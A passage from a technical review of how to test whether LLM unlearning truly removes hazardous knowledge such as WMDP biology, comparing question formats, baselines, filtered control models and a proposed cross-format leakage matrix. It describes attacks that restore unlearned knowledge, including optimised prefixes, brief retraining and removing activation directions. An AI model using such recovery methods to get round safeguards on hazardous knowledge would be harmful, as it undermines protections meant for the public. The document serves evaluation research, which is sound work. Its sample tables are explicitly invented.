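retained share = (unlearned − baseline) / (base − baseline)

All three numbers are accuracies in the same format. The baseline is what a model would score without the knowledge.

The formula comes from a simple account of guessing, in which a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the unlearned model's k by the base model's cancels the 1 − c and gives the retained share.

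Here is an invented result for a large test on beekeeping:

| Format | Base | Unlearned | Baseline | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered questions | 64% | 30% | 25% | 5/39 = 0.13 |
| Answer-text scoring | 50% | 42% | 28% | 14/22 = 0.64 |

After unlearning, the model has lost most of its advantage over guessing on the lettered questions, where it scores 30%, but has kept nearly two-thirds of it in the other format, where it scores 42%. A developer who saw only those two scores might miss this difference and conclude that the model fails most questions either way. Raw scores can also suggest a gap where there is almost none. If accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 40% to 5%, with a baseline of zero, the retained share would be 0.125, almost the same as for the lettered questions, even though 5% looks much more like forgetting than 30%.

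The retained share is unreliable when the base model scores barely above the baseline. On Joshi and colleagues' four-option questions, teaching Llama2 about the invented authors raised its accuracy by only six points. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of more than three points, so the retained share would mean very little.

### Clues in the options

The baseline for four-option questions is often higher than 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

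Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%. The estimated share of knowledge retained is 0.16 with a baseline of 25%, but −0.84 with a baseline of 46%. A model can't retain a negative amount of knowledge, so if 46% is the right baseline, the original and unlearned models can't be equally good at guessing. The unlearned model scores about 15 points below a rule that requires no biology, so it may have lost the ability to use clues, either along with the facts or instead of them.

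However, 46% is the score of a rule that someone found by looking at the answers, and a model with no knowledge of biology might not follow that rule. A question-blind baseline directly measures how well the model scores from the options alone. The researcher removes the question and scores the model's choice in the usual way.

O'Brien and colleagues applied this idea by removing every biology question that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which cut the set from 1,273 questions to 868. Three models guessing independently would all have been right on only about 20 questions, not 405. Some clues probably remain, since a question stayed in the set if one of the three models missed it.

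They also prepared 1,076 questions for answer-text scoring, leaving out those that need the full list of options, such as questions with "All of the above" as an answer.

### Models that never read the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment provides a better baseline. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list based on WMDP's biology forget set. In some versions, a classifier then checked these documents and put the harmless ones back. These are the models' accuracies, in per cent:

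| Training text | Lettered questions | Answer-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Filtered, four versions | 34.0 to 36.8 | 24.4 to 26.8 |

The filtered models never learned most of the tested material, and nobody trained them to hide anything. But suppose a researcher mistook them for unlearned versions of the unfiltered model and used 25% as the baseline. The retained share would be between 0.50 and 0.65 on lettered questions, and between −0.05 and 0.16 under answer-text scoring. The researcher would wrongly conclude that at least half of the knowledge had survived and that answer-text scoring had missed it.

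The gap has several possible causes. A model that sees all the options can use ordinary biology to rule some out, and it can use any remaining clues. The two sets of questions also differ, and the filter may have let some hazardous text through. Whatever the causes, a model of this kind scores about 35% on the lettered questions without having read the text the filter removed, so 35% is a better baseline for it than 25%.

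The main value of such a control is that it accounts for clues, difficulty and harmless background knowledge together, without separate estimates of each. If an unlearned version of the unfiltered model scored well above the filtered models in some format, these factors would be a poor explanation for the gap.

Circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit-broken models with filtered models, which had never read the hazardous text. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on lettered questions and slightly higher under answer-text scoring. The differences are small, but missing facts alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

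The control has limits. Each model needed 550 billion tokens of training, so few researchers could train a filtered version of every model they want to apply unlearning to. One model's baseline may also be wrong for a model that guesses better. The strictest filter removed more than 8% of the documents from the main training stage, including harmless biology, so the filtered models may know less than a model that lacks only the hazardous facts.

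### Tests that teach

Feng and colleagues' warning that retraining can teach a model the facts again also extends to text added to the prompt.

For retraining, they demonstrated the problem with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and therefore couldn't know anything about its invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. A similar improvement in an unlearned model therefore doesn't show that it remembered the answers.

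Feng and colleagues say the held-out questions are about different people. Their set has ten questions on each author, so this is true only if they divided it by author. Even then, Phi-1.5 may not have learned any facts. It may have become better at answering with a letter, or learned what right answers in TOFU tend to look like. The second is plausible because, in Joshi and colleagues' study, Phi-1.5 answered 68% of the four-option questions correctly before it was taught about the authors.

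Feng and colleagues also estimate how much information a prefix could carry. Łucki and colleagues, whose work they examine, optimised a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. A choice among four options takes two bits to specify, so Feng and colleagues put the information required at

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can carry up to

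100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

They conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to bring out the right answers.

The first figure is too high, because a model gets a quarter of the answers right without any help. Information theory gives the minimum for 55% accuracy on four equally likely options as

2 − h(0.45) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 bits per question

where h(0.45), about 0.99, is the uncertainty in whether an answer is right when 45% are wrong. For 1,300 questions this comes to about 380 bits, roughly a quarter of what the prefix could hold. On capacity alone, then, Feng and colleagues' case is stronger than they claim.

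The estimate shows that a prefix could hold the answers in principle, but there is little reason to think that this one did. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The procedure also pulled the unlearned model's activations towards those of the base model, which can answer the other questions, but only on the text used for the optimisation. It is hard to see how the answers to more than a thousand other questions could have entered the string this way. The unlearned model would also have to find and decode the right part of an apparently meaningless string for each question.

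Feng and colleagues offer an experiment as further support. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, and used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers from the copy, but because the original model had never undergone unlearning, the prefix may also have just helped it use knowledge it already had, for example by weakening a preference for one letter. A stricter version would train the copy on deliberately wrong answers, because if the original model then gave those answers, they must have come from the prefix.

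The filtered models are useful here too, because any large recovery in their scores must come from the test. O'Brien and colleagues optimised a prefix on 32 held-out questions, and the filtered models resisted it well, especially under answer-text scoring. Changing the models' activations directly was "surprisingly effective" on lettered questions, but not under answer-text scoring. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. So an attack can raise the lettered score of a model that lacks the knowledge, probably by making it better at taking the test rather than by giving it the answers.

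A control can also separate what retraining teaches from what it uncovers. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, retrained several models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions in their forget set. One was a control that had learned only about the other authors. The average probability of the right answers across the forget set then rose by these amounts:

| Model | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
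| Never taught the forget set | 0.05 |
| SHRED, the paper's own method | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

The control learned very little from the 40 questions, so they can hardly explain the much larger rises after NPO and RMU. Some of those rises may still not be memory, because unlearning had pushed the probability of the right answers close to zero, and a model with no information about the authors would give plausible answers a somewhat higher probability.

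### Questions that the forget set never covered

Hu and colleagues also checked whether WMDP's forget sets contain the answers to its questions. They searched the forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Even when a word in the answer matches one in the forget set, the match may mean little. The researchers read the first five matches in cybersecurity and judged only one genuine. That question was about a hacking tool, and the forget set shows a closely related command for it. In another match, the answer contained "special", which matched "specially" in a document about the graphics memory of Android phones. A third question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than remember.

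From these five matches, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set covers about 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches, of which one was genuine, are far too few to support that estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a third. The search could also miss real coverage, because it excluded words of fewer than seven letters and would not find a fact stated in different terms.

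Zephyr scored 44% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning, 19 points above guessing. Suppose the forget set covers 15% of the questions and Zephyr knows those about as well as the rest. A method that erased everything in the forget set and nothing else would lower its score by only about three points, to 41%. Hu and colleagues report a fall of about three to five points for their own method. RMU lowered Zephyr's score to 28.2%, which means much of its effect must have fallen on questions that its training text didn't answer.

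Poor coverage in the forget set can't create a gap between formats by itself, because the same facts are missing however the questions are asked. But it does affect what a gap shows about the method. If an unlearned model still ranks the right answers first on uncovered questions, the method hasn't failed to erase anything it was given. For a developer worried about misuse, the remaining knowledge is equally dangerous whether or not the forget set covered it.

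### Reading the recovered answers

A rise in accuracy is easier to interpret if someone also reads the model's outputs. One researcher took six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned biology and trained them on school maths problems. The problems contain no answers about viruses, yet the RMU version's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the base model's 73.2%. Measured above a 25% baseline, its retained share of the base model's accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.92.

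The same training raised the biology accuracy of a gradient difference version from 26.4% to 54.1%, but that model's MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. It had been failing multiple-choice questions on every subject, so much of the apparent recovery of biology knowledge may have come from regaining its general ability to answer such questions.

In a separate experiment, the researcher removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' activations, then read explanations for a sample of the answers that changed. The explanations supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for the RMU version and 47% for a variant of RMU. The others contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it, or made no sense.

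These percentages probably understate how much of the recovery was genuine. Even on questions that the two unlearned models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer, so the fair baseline for the 40 to 47% on recovered questions is 60 to 63%. The samples were small, but they suggest that a sizeable part of the recovery was real and that accuracy alone overstated it.

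### When a gap is strong evidence

A retained share clearly above zero in any format is evidence that some knowledge survived, provided that the baseline is right and the test didn't supply the answers. The direction of the gap between formats helps show how the unlearning worked.

In the toy model of letter and answer-text scoring, a fifth of the original preference for cool smoke was enough to pick the right letter but not the right text. If a model keeps more of its accuracy in the easier format, that may therefore mean only that its knowledge has become weaker. Weaker knowledge could partly explain why Ye and colleagues' models kept more of their performance on multiple choice than on simple questions.

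If the base model could answer a question in both formats, weakening the fact can't make the model fail the easier format and pass the harder one, because a fact still strong enough for the harder format is also strong enough for the easier one. So when an unlearned model consistently shows this pattern, unlearning must have disrupted how it answers in the easier format. The invented beekeeping test suggests such a disruption, because the base model did better with letters but the unlearned model kept more accuracy under answer-text scoring.

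The overall share of accuracy that survives unlearning in each format isn't quite enough to establish overfitting to the format. A harder format may detect only the facts that the base model knew best, and these might also survive unlearning best. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing results on questions that the base model answered correctly in both formats, though they would still have to allow for lucky answers. A gap is the strongest evidence when it favours the harder format on the same questions, is too large to be chance, and remains after comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

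Low scores in every format are weaker evidence of unlearning than they seem, because one disruption can lower them all. Shone and Dunlap raised the K-FADE and CUT models' low answer-text scores by removing a single direction. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered accuracy both on lettered questions and under answer-text scoring, but its protection quickly disappeared when they trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not improve when trained on the same text, so the text can't have taught the circuit-broken models the answers.

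Disruption can even stop a model from using an answer it has been given. O'Brien and colleagues gave models biology questions along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, as one would expect from models that lack the facts but can read. Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking did badly, even with the abstract.

If knowledge is absent, retraining should also be slow to restore it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous biology papers, about 300 million tokens of text. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues retrained an RMU model on five examples from the retain set and raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, two points below the base model's.

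## Can unlearning be made to hold across formats?

Researchers have tried to make forgetting less dependent on format by varying the wording of the forget set, by changing how the model represents the subject, and by training only the layers that recall the fact. A fair test of these methods requires a question format that was not used in the unlearning. If a developer adds fill-in-the-blank questions to the unlearning data and the model then fails fill-in-the-blank questions, it may only have learned to fail one more format. This is a serious possibility because Paul and colleagues used questions in four formats for unlearning, and the unlearning still often failed to carry over.

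### Varying the wording of the forget set

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning from similarly worded questions suppressed the opening of each answer more than the name at the end. Their remedy, syntactic diversification, rewords the questions before unlearning but keeps the answers the same. For example, TOFU's question about the author born in Kuwait City on a particular date becomes a remark that someone born there that day later became a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the researchers discarded any that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another.

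Varying the wording might help because most of the training updates otherwise go toward the repeated wording. If ten questions have ten different patterns, training pushes less against any one opening and has to lower the probability of the names as well.

The results fit this account. The average loss on the names rose to about the same level as the loss on the repeated words. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the model gave 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later, compared with about 90% without the rewriting. Questions rewritten by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, worked nearly as well.

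Retraining also stopped bringing the names back. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the model recovered none of them from retraining on TOFU's questions about other authors' names. But this test may flatter the method. Yoon and colleagues measure the similarity of two questions as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

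The retraining questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the original forget questions but only 0.22 to the rewritten ones, about the same as for the retraining set that recovered nothing in the earlier comparison (0.23). The attack suited the old wording, so a fairer test would retrain the model on questions about other authors in the new wordings. The experiment with supplied openings doesn't have this weakness, because the openings come from answers that nobody rewrote.

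The rewriting also reduced the damage to other knowledge, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the model needing fewer steps to forget. These are the scores for word overlap with the correct answers:

| Questions about | Original forget set | Rewritten forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.104 | 0.405 |
| Real authors | 0.261 | 0.426 |
| World facts | 0.836 | 0.858 |

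The improvement on the retain set is large, but 0.405 is still far below the 0.938 that Joshi and colleagues' Llama2 scored on retain-set authors before unlearning.

All of these tests use open-ended questions that ask for a full name. The supplied opening comes closest to another format because it resembles a fill-in-the-blank question, but its sentence comes from the unlearning data. So the evidence shows that varied wording helps with other wordings of the same task, but we don't know whether it would help with lettered multiple-choice questions.

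### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues argue that a developer can never train on every possible format, so unlearning should act on something that all formats have in common. For questions about Stephen King, that is the concept of Stephen King. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes the model process his name as if it were someone else's, such as Donald Trump's. It changes one matrix in one MLP and involves no training:

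1. Run five sentences that contain "Stephen King" through the model. At the last token of the name, record the activations of the MLP's neurons and average them. Call the result k.
2. At the same layer, record the average residual stream for "Stephen King" and for "Donald Trump". Subtract the first from the second to get R, the change that would turn one concept into the other.
3. Update the MLP's output matrix W, whose columns are the fixed vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream, so that it adds R whenever the activations look like k.

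The update is

W_new = W + R kᵀP (k kᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and P is a projection that protects other knowledge. The researchers collect activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and P removes the part of any activation that lies in the directions those entries use. Since k kᵀ has rank one, the formula simplifies to

W_new = W + R kᵀP / (1 + c), with c = kᵀPk

For any activation x, the MLP's output therefore changes by R × (kᵀPx) / (1 + c). If x = k, the change is R × c / (1 + c), so with c = 9 the output moves 90% of the way from King to Trump. If x lies entirely in the protected directions, Px is zero and the output doesn't change.

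The formula contains no question, answer or letter, so the edit should work in any format that mentions the name. But a question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?" identifies King without naming him, so it may never produce an activation like k. The edit also leaves the facts about King in the other layers, so the model might still retrieve them another way.

The next table compares ROCR with whichever of gradient ascent, NPO, rejection tuning (RT) and DPO caused the most forgetting in each format. The figures are percentage falls in the average probability of the right answer, for the people the model should forget and for other people:

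| Model and format | ROCR, forget | ROCR, others | Best baseline, forget | Same baseline, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, simple question | 71.5 | 3.5 | RT 58.1 | 48.1 |
| Llama, fill-in-the-blank | 59.6 | 7.8 | NPO 53.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.5 | 3.1 | Gradient ascent 20.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama, spelled out | 28.7 | 1.8 | RT 19.2 | 13.9 |
| Mistral, simple question | 59.0 | 7.2 | NPO 53.1 | 27.4 |
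| Mistral, fill-in-the-blank | 44.9 | 6.4 | NPO 55.2 | 31.6 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 18.7 | 1.9 | RT 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Mistral, spelled out | 22.2 | −3.2 (a rise) | NPO 79.5 | 71.6 |

ROCR causes the most forgetting in six of the eight rows. In the other two, NPO does much more damage to answers about other people. ROCR's selectivity is more impressive than its forgetting, since it never lowers the probability of answers about other people by more than 8%.

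The forgetting still depends on the format. With a baseline of 25% for multiple choice and zero for simple questions, Llama retains 0.62 of the right answer's probability on multiple choice and 0.29 on simple questions. Mistral retains 0.71 and 0.41. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice options don't include the facts about Trump that the model now tends to give. The information it retains about King may then be enough to select the right option.

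The edit used only sentences containing the name, not the test formats. But the researchers compared layers on the same benchmark and found that fairly early ones worked best, so the choice of layer may have slightly favoured these formats. They also tested only what a user could get by asking plain questions, without optimised prompts or access to the weights.

Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to other targets. Famous people worked better than obscure ones, and random noise worked slightly worse than a real concept. Redirecting the name to a refusal worked best on simple questions, but the results varied more between formats. This is consistent with the results for RT and DPO, which also train refusals and transferred poorly.

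The method is quick, taking 21 seconds per person compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO, but its answers can be false. One edited model answered *The Art of the Deal* when asked for King's first published novel. Someone who wants a company to delete their personal data might not want a model to give them another person's biography. It is also unclear how the method would apply to a subject such as cybersecurity, which has no single name to redirect.

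### Training only the layers that recall the fact

An earlier proposal, from Guo, Syed and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), is to train only the MLPs that look up the fact. They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The method assumes that recall happens in two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in the early layers add information about the athlete, including the sport. Later components then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Training that changes only the later stage may block one kind of answer but leave the information available for others.

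To find these MLPs, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they used a form of activation patching to identify first the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that supply those components with information.

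The unlearning loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is p, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. In plain gradient ascent, the gradient has magnitude 1 − p, which grows instead.

In one experiment, the researchers made the models forget that basketball players play basketball. The training prompt was "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and a lettered test then offered four sports. They repeated the training on different parts of the model, including parts chosen by attribution patching and causal tracing, two methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer. The accuracies are in per cent:

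| Part trained | Basketball players, training prompt | Basketball players, lettered | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

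Unlearning clearly overfits the format when attribution patching selects the components to train. The model never completes the training prompt correctly, yet it picks the right letter on 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup MLPs instead avoids this and barely affects performance on the other athletes or MMLU. Training the whole model mostly does the same, scoring 19.6% on the multiple-choice questions, so it is much better here than training the wrong components.

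Accuracies of 11.0% and 19.6% are also below the 25% expected from guessing. "Basketball" is the right answer to every question in the forget set and to none about the other athletes, so a model could pass by avoiding that word for every athlete. Another experiment rules out this shortcut by training the models to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. On lettered questions, only the version with edited fact-lookup MLPs reliably chose the new sport, and it beat the others by more than 40%. This is strong evidence that the change carried over to a format outside the training data, although replacing a fact isn't quite the same as removing it.

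Training did not include the lettered format, and the researchers chose their learning rates without looking at the lettered scores. They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half rose to as much as 63% for causal tracing, but only to about 20% for the fact-lookup MLPs. Here too, training the whole model or random components was competitive with training the fact-lookup MLPs.

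Facts about sport are unusually simple, with only three possible answers. On the more varied facts, the fact-lookup version again did best on lettered questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. But because the same neurons are often involved in several subjects, removing a whole field of knowledge this way could cause more side effects than removing a few dozen facts.

Later work gives the general idea less support. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the success of unlearning was not causally related to targeting the parameters that localisation methods had selected. Guo and colleagues had already argued, in response to an earlier paper by Hase and others, that such failures come from localisation methods that trace only the output, like the two that did badly in Guo and colleagues' tests. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where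 an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain facts before it is trained on them, so that researchers can check whether an unlearning method changes the right parameters.

Developers could also isolate hazardous knowledge during pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method from AE Studio and Anthropic that gives each hazardous subject its own module. Deleting a module has about the same effect as never training on that subject. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* confirms that the evaluation did not cover practical tasks. There is therefore no evidence yet from lettered, fill-in-the-blank or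 open-ended questions.

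## Which format checks should accompany a claim of forgetting?

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers who evaluate unlearning publish a cross-format leakage matrix, a table of how much forget-set knowledge each model shows in each question format. This follows from their principle of "downstream task awareness", or testing a model in the ways people will use it. Their other principle, minimal information injection, is that a test shouldn't supply the answers. They suggest setting and disclosing a limit on how much information an attack may add.

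Their own example compares Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions on three tests, using the first 100 questions of each WMDP subject. In the first test, the correct letter must score higher than the other three letters. In the second, it must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In the third, the model must write the answer. Unlearning lowered the success rate slightly in the first test and much more in the second. In the third, RMU lowered it on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the base model's.

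These success rates differ from ordinary accuracies because the researchers searched, for each question, for a string of tokens that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if a short enough string worked. Even one token could carry enough information to supply the answer letter, which may be why the first test barely separates the models. A matrix based on ordinary prompts would be easier to interpret, with any attacks in a separate table.

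Feng and colleagues don't specify which formats to include or what result should refute a claim of forgetting. The procedure below is an inference from how unlearned models have failed, not a published standard.

### Building the matrix

The matrix has a row for each format and a column for each model: the base model, the unlearned model and, where one exists, a control that never learned the forget set. Such controls are more common than they used to be. Of the four benchmarks Hu and colleagues use, TOFU, MUSE (news articles and books) and Hubble (models trained from scratch for research on memorisation) each have one, but RWKU, which tests knowledge of real people and things, does not.

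A control also shows when a score is too low. Hu and colleagues flag a method if its forget-set score is below 30% of the control's. On the MUSE books, the control gave the right answers an average probability of 0.289, and a version of RMU gave them 0.002. The same RMU model scored zero on the retain set, so its low forget-set score doesn't show selective forgetting.

Without a control, the developer can use a question-blind baseline for formats with options and, as a first approximation, zero for the others. The retained share then puts all formats on one scale.

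Every row should cover the same facts. If the lettered questions cover one set of facts and the open-ended questions another, a gap between their scores may only mean that one set was better known. A developer can avoid this by listing the facts first, writing a question about each one in every format, and dropping any fact that doesn't fit them all.

Results on questions the model knew before unlearning should be reported alongside the full results, because a model can't forget what it never knew. Comparisons between formats should also be paired, by counting the questions the unlearned model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. To estimate uncertainty, Fan and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their results and recalculated the score each time. The same procedure works for retained shares if each resample keeps a question's results in all formats together.

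At least one format should be unseen, so the developer should not have used it for unlearning or for choosing settings such as the learning rate. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* provides a precedent, because it tests models with multiple-choice questions but doesn't use that format for unlearning. One of its methods, Random Incorrect Answer, turns each wrong option into a plain-text statement and trains the model on it. Lettered questions are unseen for this method, but answer-text scoring is not fully unseen, because the training directly raises the probability of the wrong answers' text.

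If the retained share in any row differs from zero by more than its margin of error, the developer should stop claiming that the knowledge is gone and instead name the formats in which it no longer appears.

### Checks that reuse the lettered questions

The easiest check is the valid-letter rate. It detects when a score is low because the model often gave no letter, as happened with Doshi and Cooper Stickland's LLMU model. It also guards against mistaking restored formatting for recovered knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* concludes that output formatting explains many reported recoveries better than retrieved knowledge does. If the rate is well below the base model's, the developer should withdraw any accuracy figure that counts missing letters as errors and report letter scoring instead. The check can't detect a model that reliably gives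 the wrong letter.

The replies also show how often the model chooses each letter. Farrell, Lau and Conmy report in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) that an RMU version of the small model Gemma-2b-it answered A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% for the base model. When a model favors one letter this strongly, the next check should be to change the order of the options.

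Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning only on questions the base model could answer reliably, meaning correctly in every order of the options. Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, but only 172 in all 24 orders. This filter excludes questions answered correctly through a preference for one letter, since a model that always answers A is right in six of the 24 orders. It can still include questions answered correctly from the options' wording, because a model that always picks the longest option makes the same choice in every order.

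The unlearning method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features correspond to recognisable topics. When a chosen feature becomes active, the method sets it to a negative value. One test used a feature that responded to text about evolution and adaptation, with a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to about −20 moved the model from over 99% confidence in the correct letter, A, to over 99% confidence in C.

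The change worked in 19 of the 24 orders. For other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24, so a test in only one order could make a very unreliable change look successful. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be right in at most six orders. That limit makes sense as an average but is too strict for a single question, because a model that guessed at random in each order would be right in more than six about 39% of the time. They also note that a model whose knowledge has been destroyed might answer inconsistently across the orders, while one that has learned a replacement would keep choosing the same wrong option.

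Even if the model fails with the answer options in all 24 orders, that doesn't show that a fact is gone. This method changes only the activations while the model runs, so the weights still contain everything they did before.

Four orderings of the options are enough for most purposes if each option appears once beside each letter. A random guesser would answer correctly in all four orderings on only about one question in 256. The developer can also replace A to D with other labels, such as the Q, Z, R and X that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, and test the base model with the same labels in case they lower its accuracy too. If accuracy recovers under the new labels, unlearning has suppressed particular letters, and the developer should withdraw the claim that the model performs at chance. If the model can no longer connect any option to any label, accuracy will stay low in every version.

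Answer-text scoring doesn't use labels, so it can detect that problem, and it can reuse most of the old questions. If the model scores clearly above the control on the same questions, the developer can claim only that the model's choice of letters has changed. A low score is less informative, as results from the K-FADE and CUT models showed.

Reworded templates take a little more work, because someone must check that the meaning hasn't changed. They detect forgetting that depends on particular words around the question. At least one version should add an irrelevant passage, since ELM's forgetting withstood rewording but not an added passage. The developer should report the valid-letter rate for every version. To avoid overstating the highest score, the developer can choose the version that scores highest on half of the questions and report its score on the other half. If that score is clearly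 higher than the original template's, the claim should cover only the original template. Disruption that the topic itself triggers will usually persist under all these changes.

### Checks that need new questions

Fill-in-the-blank questions and true-false pairs show whether forgetting carries over to a different task. Someone has to rewrite each fact to fit these formats, but a program can still score the answers. For true-false pairs, the developer should compare the two statements in each pair instead of scoring them separately. If the model scores near the control on lettered questions but well above it on either of these formats, the developer should limit the claim to lettered questions. Fill-in-the-blank questions can miss knowledge that is too weak to produce the exact words, and true-false pairs can miss it if unlearning has damaged the model's ability to judge statements.

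Open-ended answers come last because someone has to grade them. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges, and the strictness of the judge made a visible difference to the scores:

| Judge | Original model | RMU | RMU as a share of original | ELM | ELM as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 70% | 16% | 0.23 | 38% | 0.54 |
| Larger version | 72% | 17% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.56 |
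| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 12% | 0.19 | 31% | 0.50 |

GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer answers from every model in the table, so the shares vary less than the original model's scores might suggest. A developer would lose this advantage by grading the base model with one judge and the unlearned model with another.

The prompt for an open-ended question should also leave out the options. In Fan and colleagues' paper, one of the original model's answers begins with "B.", which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If they were, the model only had to copy the right one.

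Wrong answers need sorting into refusals, gibberish and sensible mistakes, since a refusal may hide a fact that the model would give if someone asked again. Gu and colleagues therefore ask a follow-up question after each refusal and multiply two rates:

refusals that last = share refused at first × share of those refused again

If a model refuses 80% of the questions and then repeats half of those refusals, the result is 40%. The researchers intend this as a test of ordinary conversation, not of resistance to determined attackers.

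If the model writes the right answers more often than the control, the developer should withdraw any claim that it won't reveal the knowledge to users. If it never writes them but does well in other formats, the developer may still be able to make the narrower claim that the model doesn't state these facts when someone asks directly. That may be enough for a company worried about what its chatbot tells customers, but not for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain it.

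### A sample report

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget beekeeping, using ordinary text about bees, and chose the learning rate based on the model's score on the standard lettered questions. The test covers 400 facts, each written in every format, and the developer also has a control model that was never trained on text about bees. All the numbers are invented.

| Format | Base | Unlearned | Control | Retained share |
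|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered, standard template | 70% | 31% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Lettered, average of four orders | 68% | 32% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Lettered, reworded template | 66% | 34% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Answer-text scoring | 55% | 43% | 30% | 0.52 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 40% | 18% | 4% | 0.39 |
| True-false pairs | 78% | 66% | 54% | 0.50 |
| Open-ended | 45% | 12% | 5% | 0.18 |

The valid-letter rate is 99% for the base model and 97% for the unlearned one, so missing letters can't explain the fall in the first row. Changing the order or the template makes little difference. With the first three rows alone, the developer would have a good case that the model had forgotten about bees.

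The other four rows contradict this. Even in the open-ended test, where the retained share is lowest, the unlearned model gives 48 right answers compared with the control's 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

A paired comparison makes the gap between letters and answer text clearer. The base model answered 190 of the questions correctly in both formats. On these, the unlearned model's results are:

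| | Right by answer text | Wrong by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Right by letter | 38 | 22 |
| Wrong by letter | 84 | 46 |

The two formats give different results on 106 questions. If both were equally good at revealing the model's knowledge, these would split about 53 to 53, with a standard error of about five. The actual split is 84 to 22.

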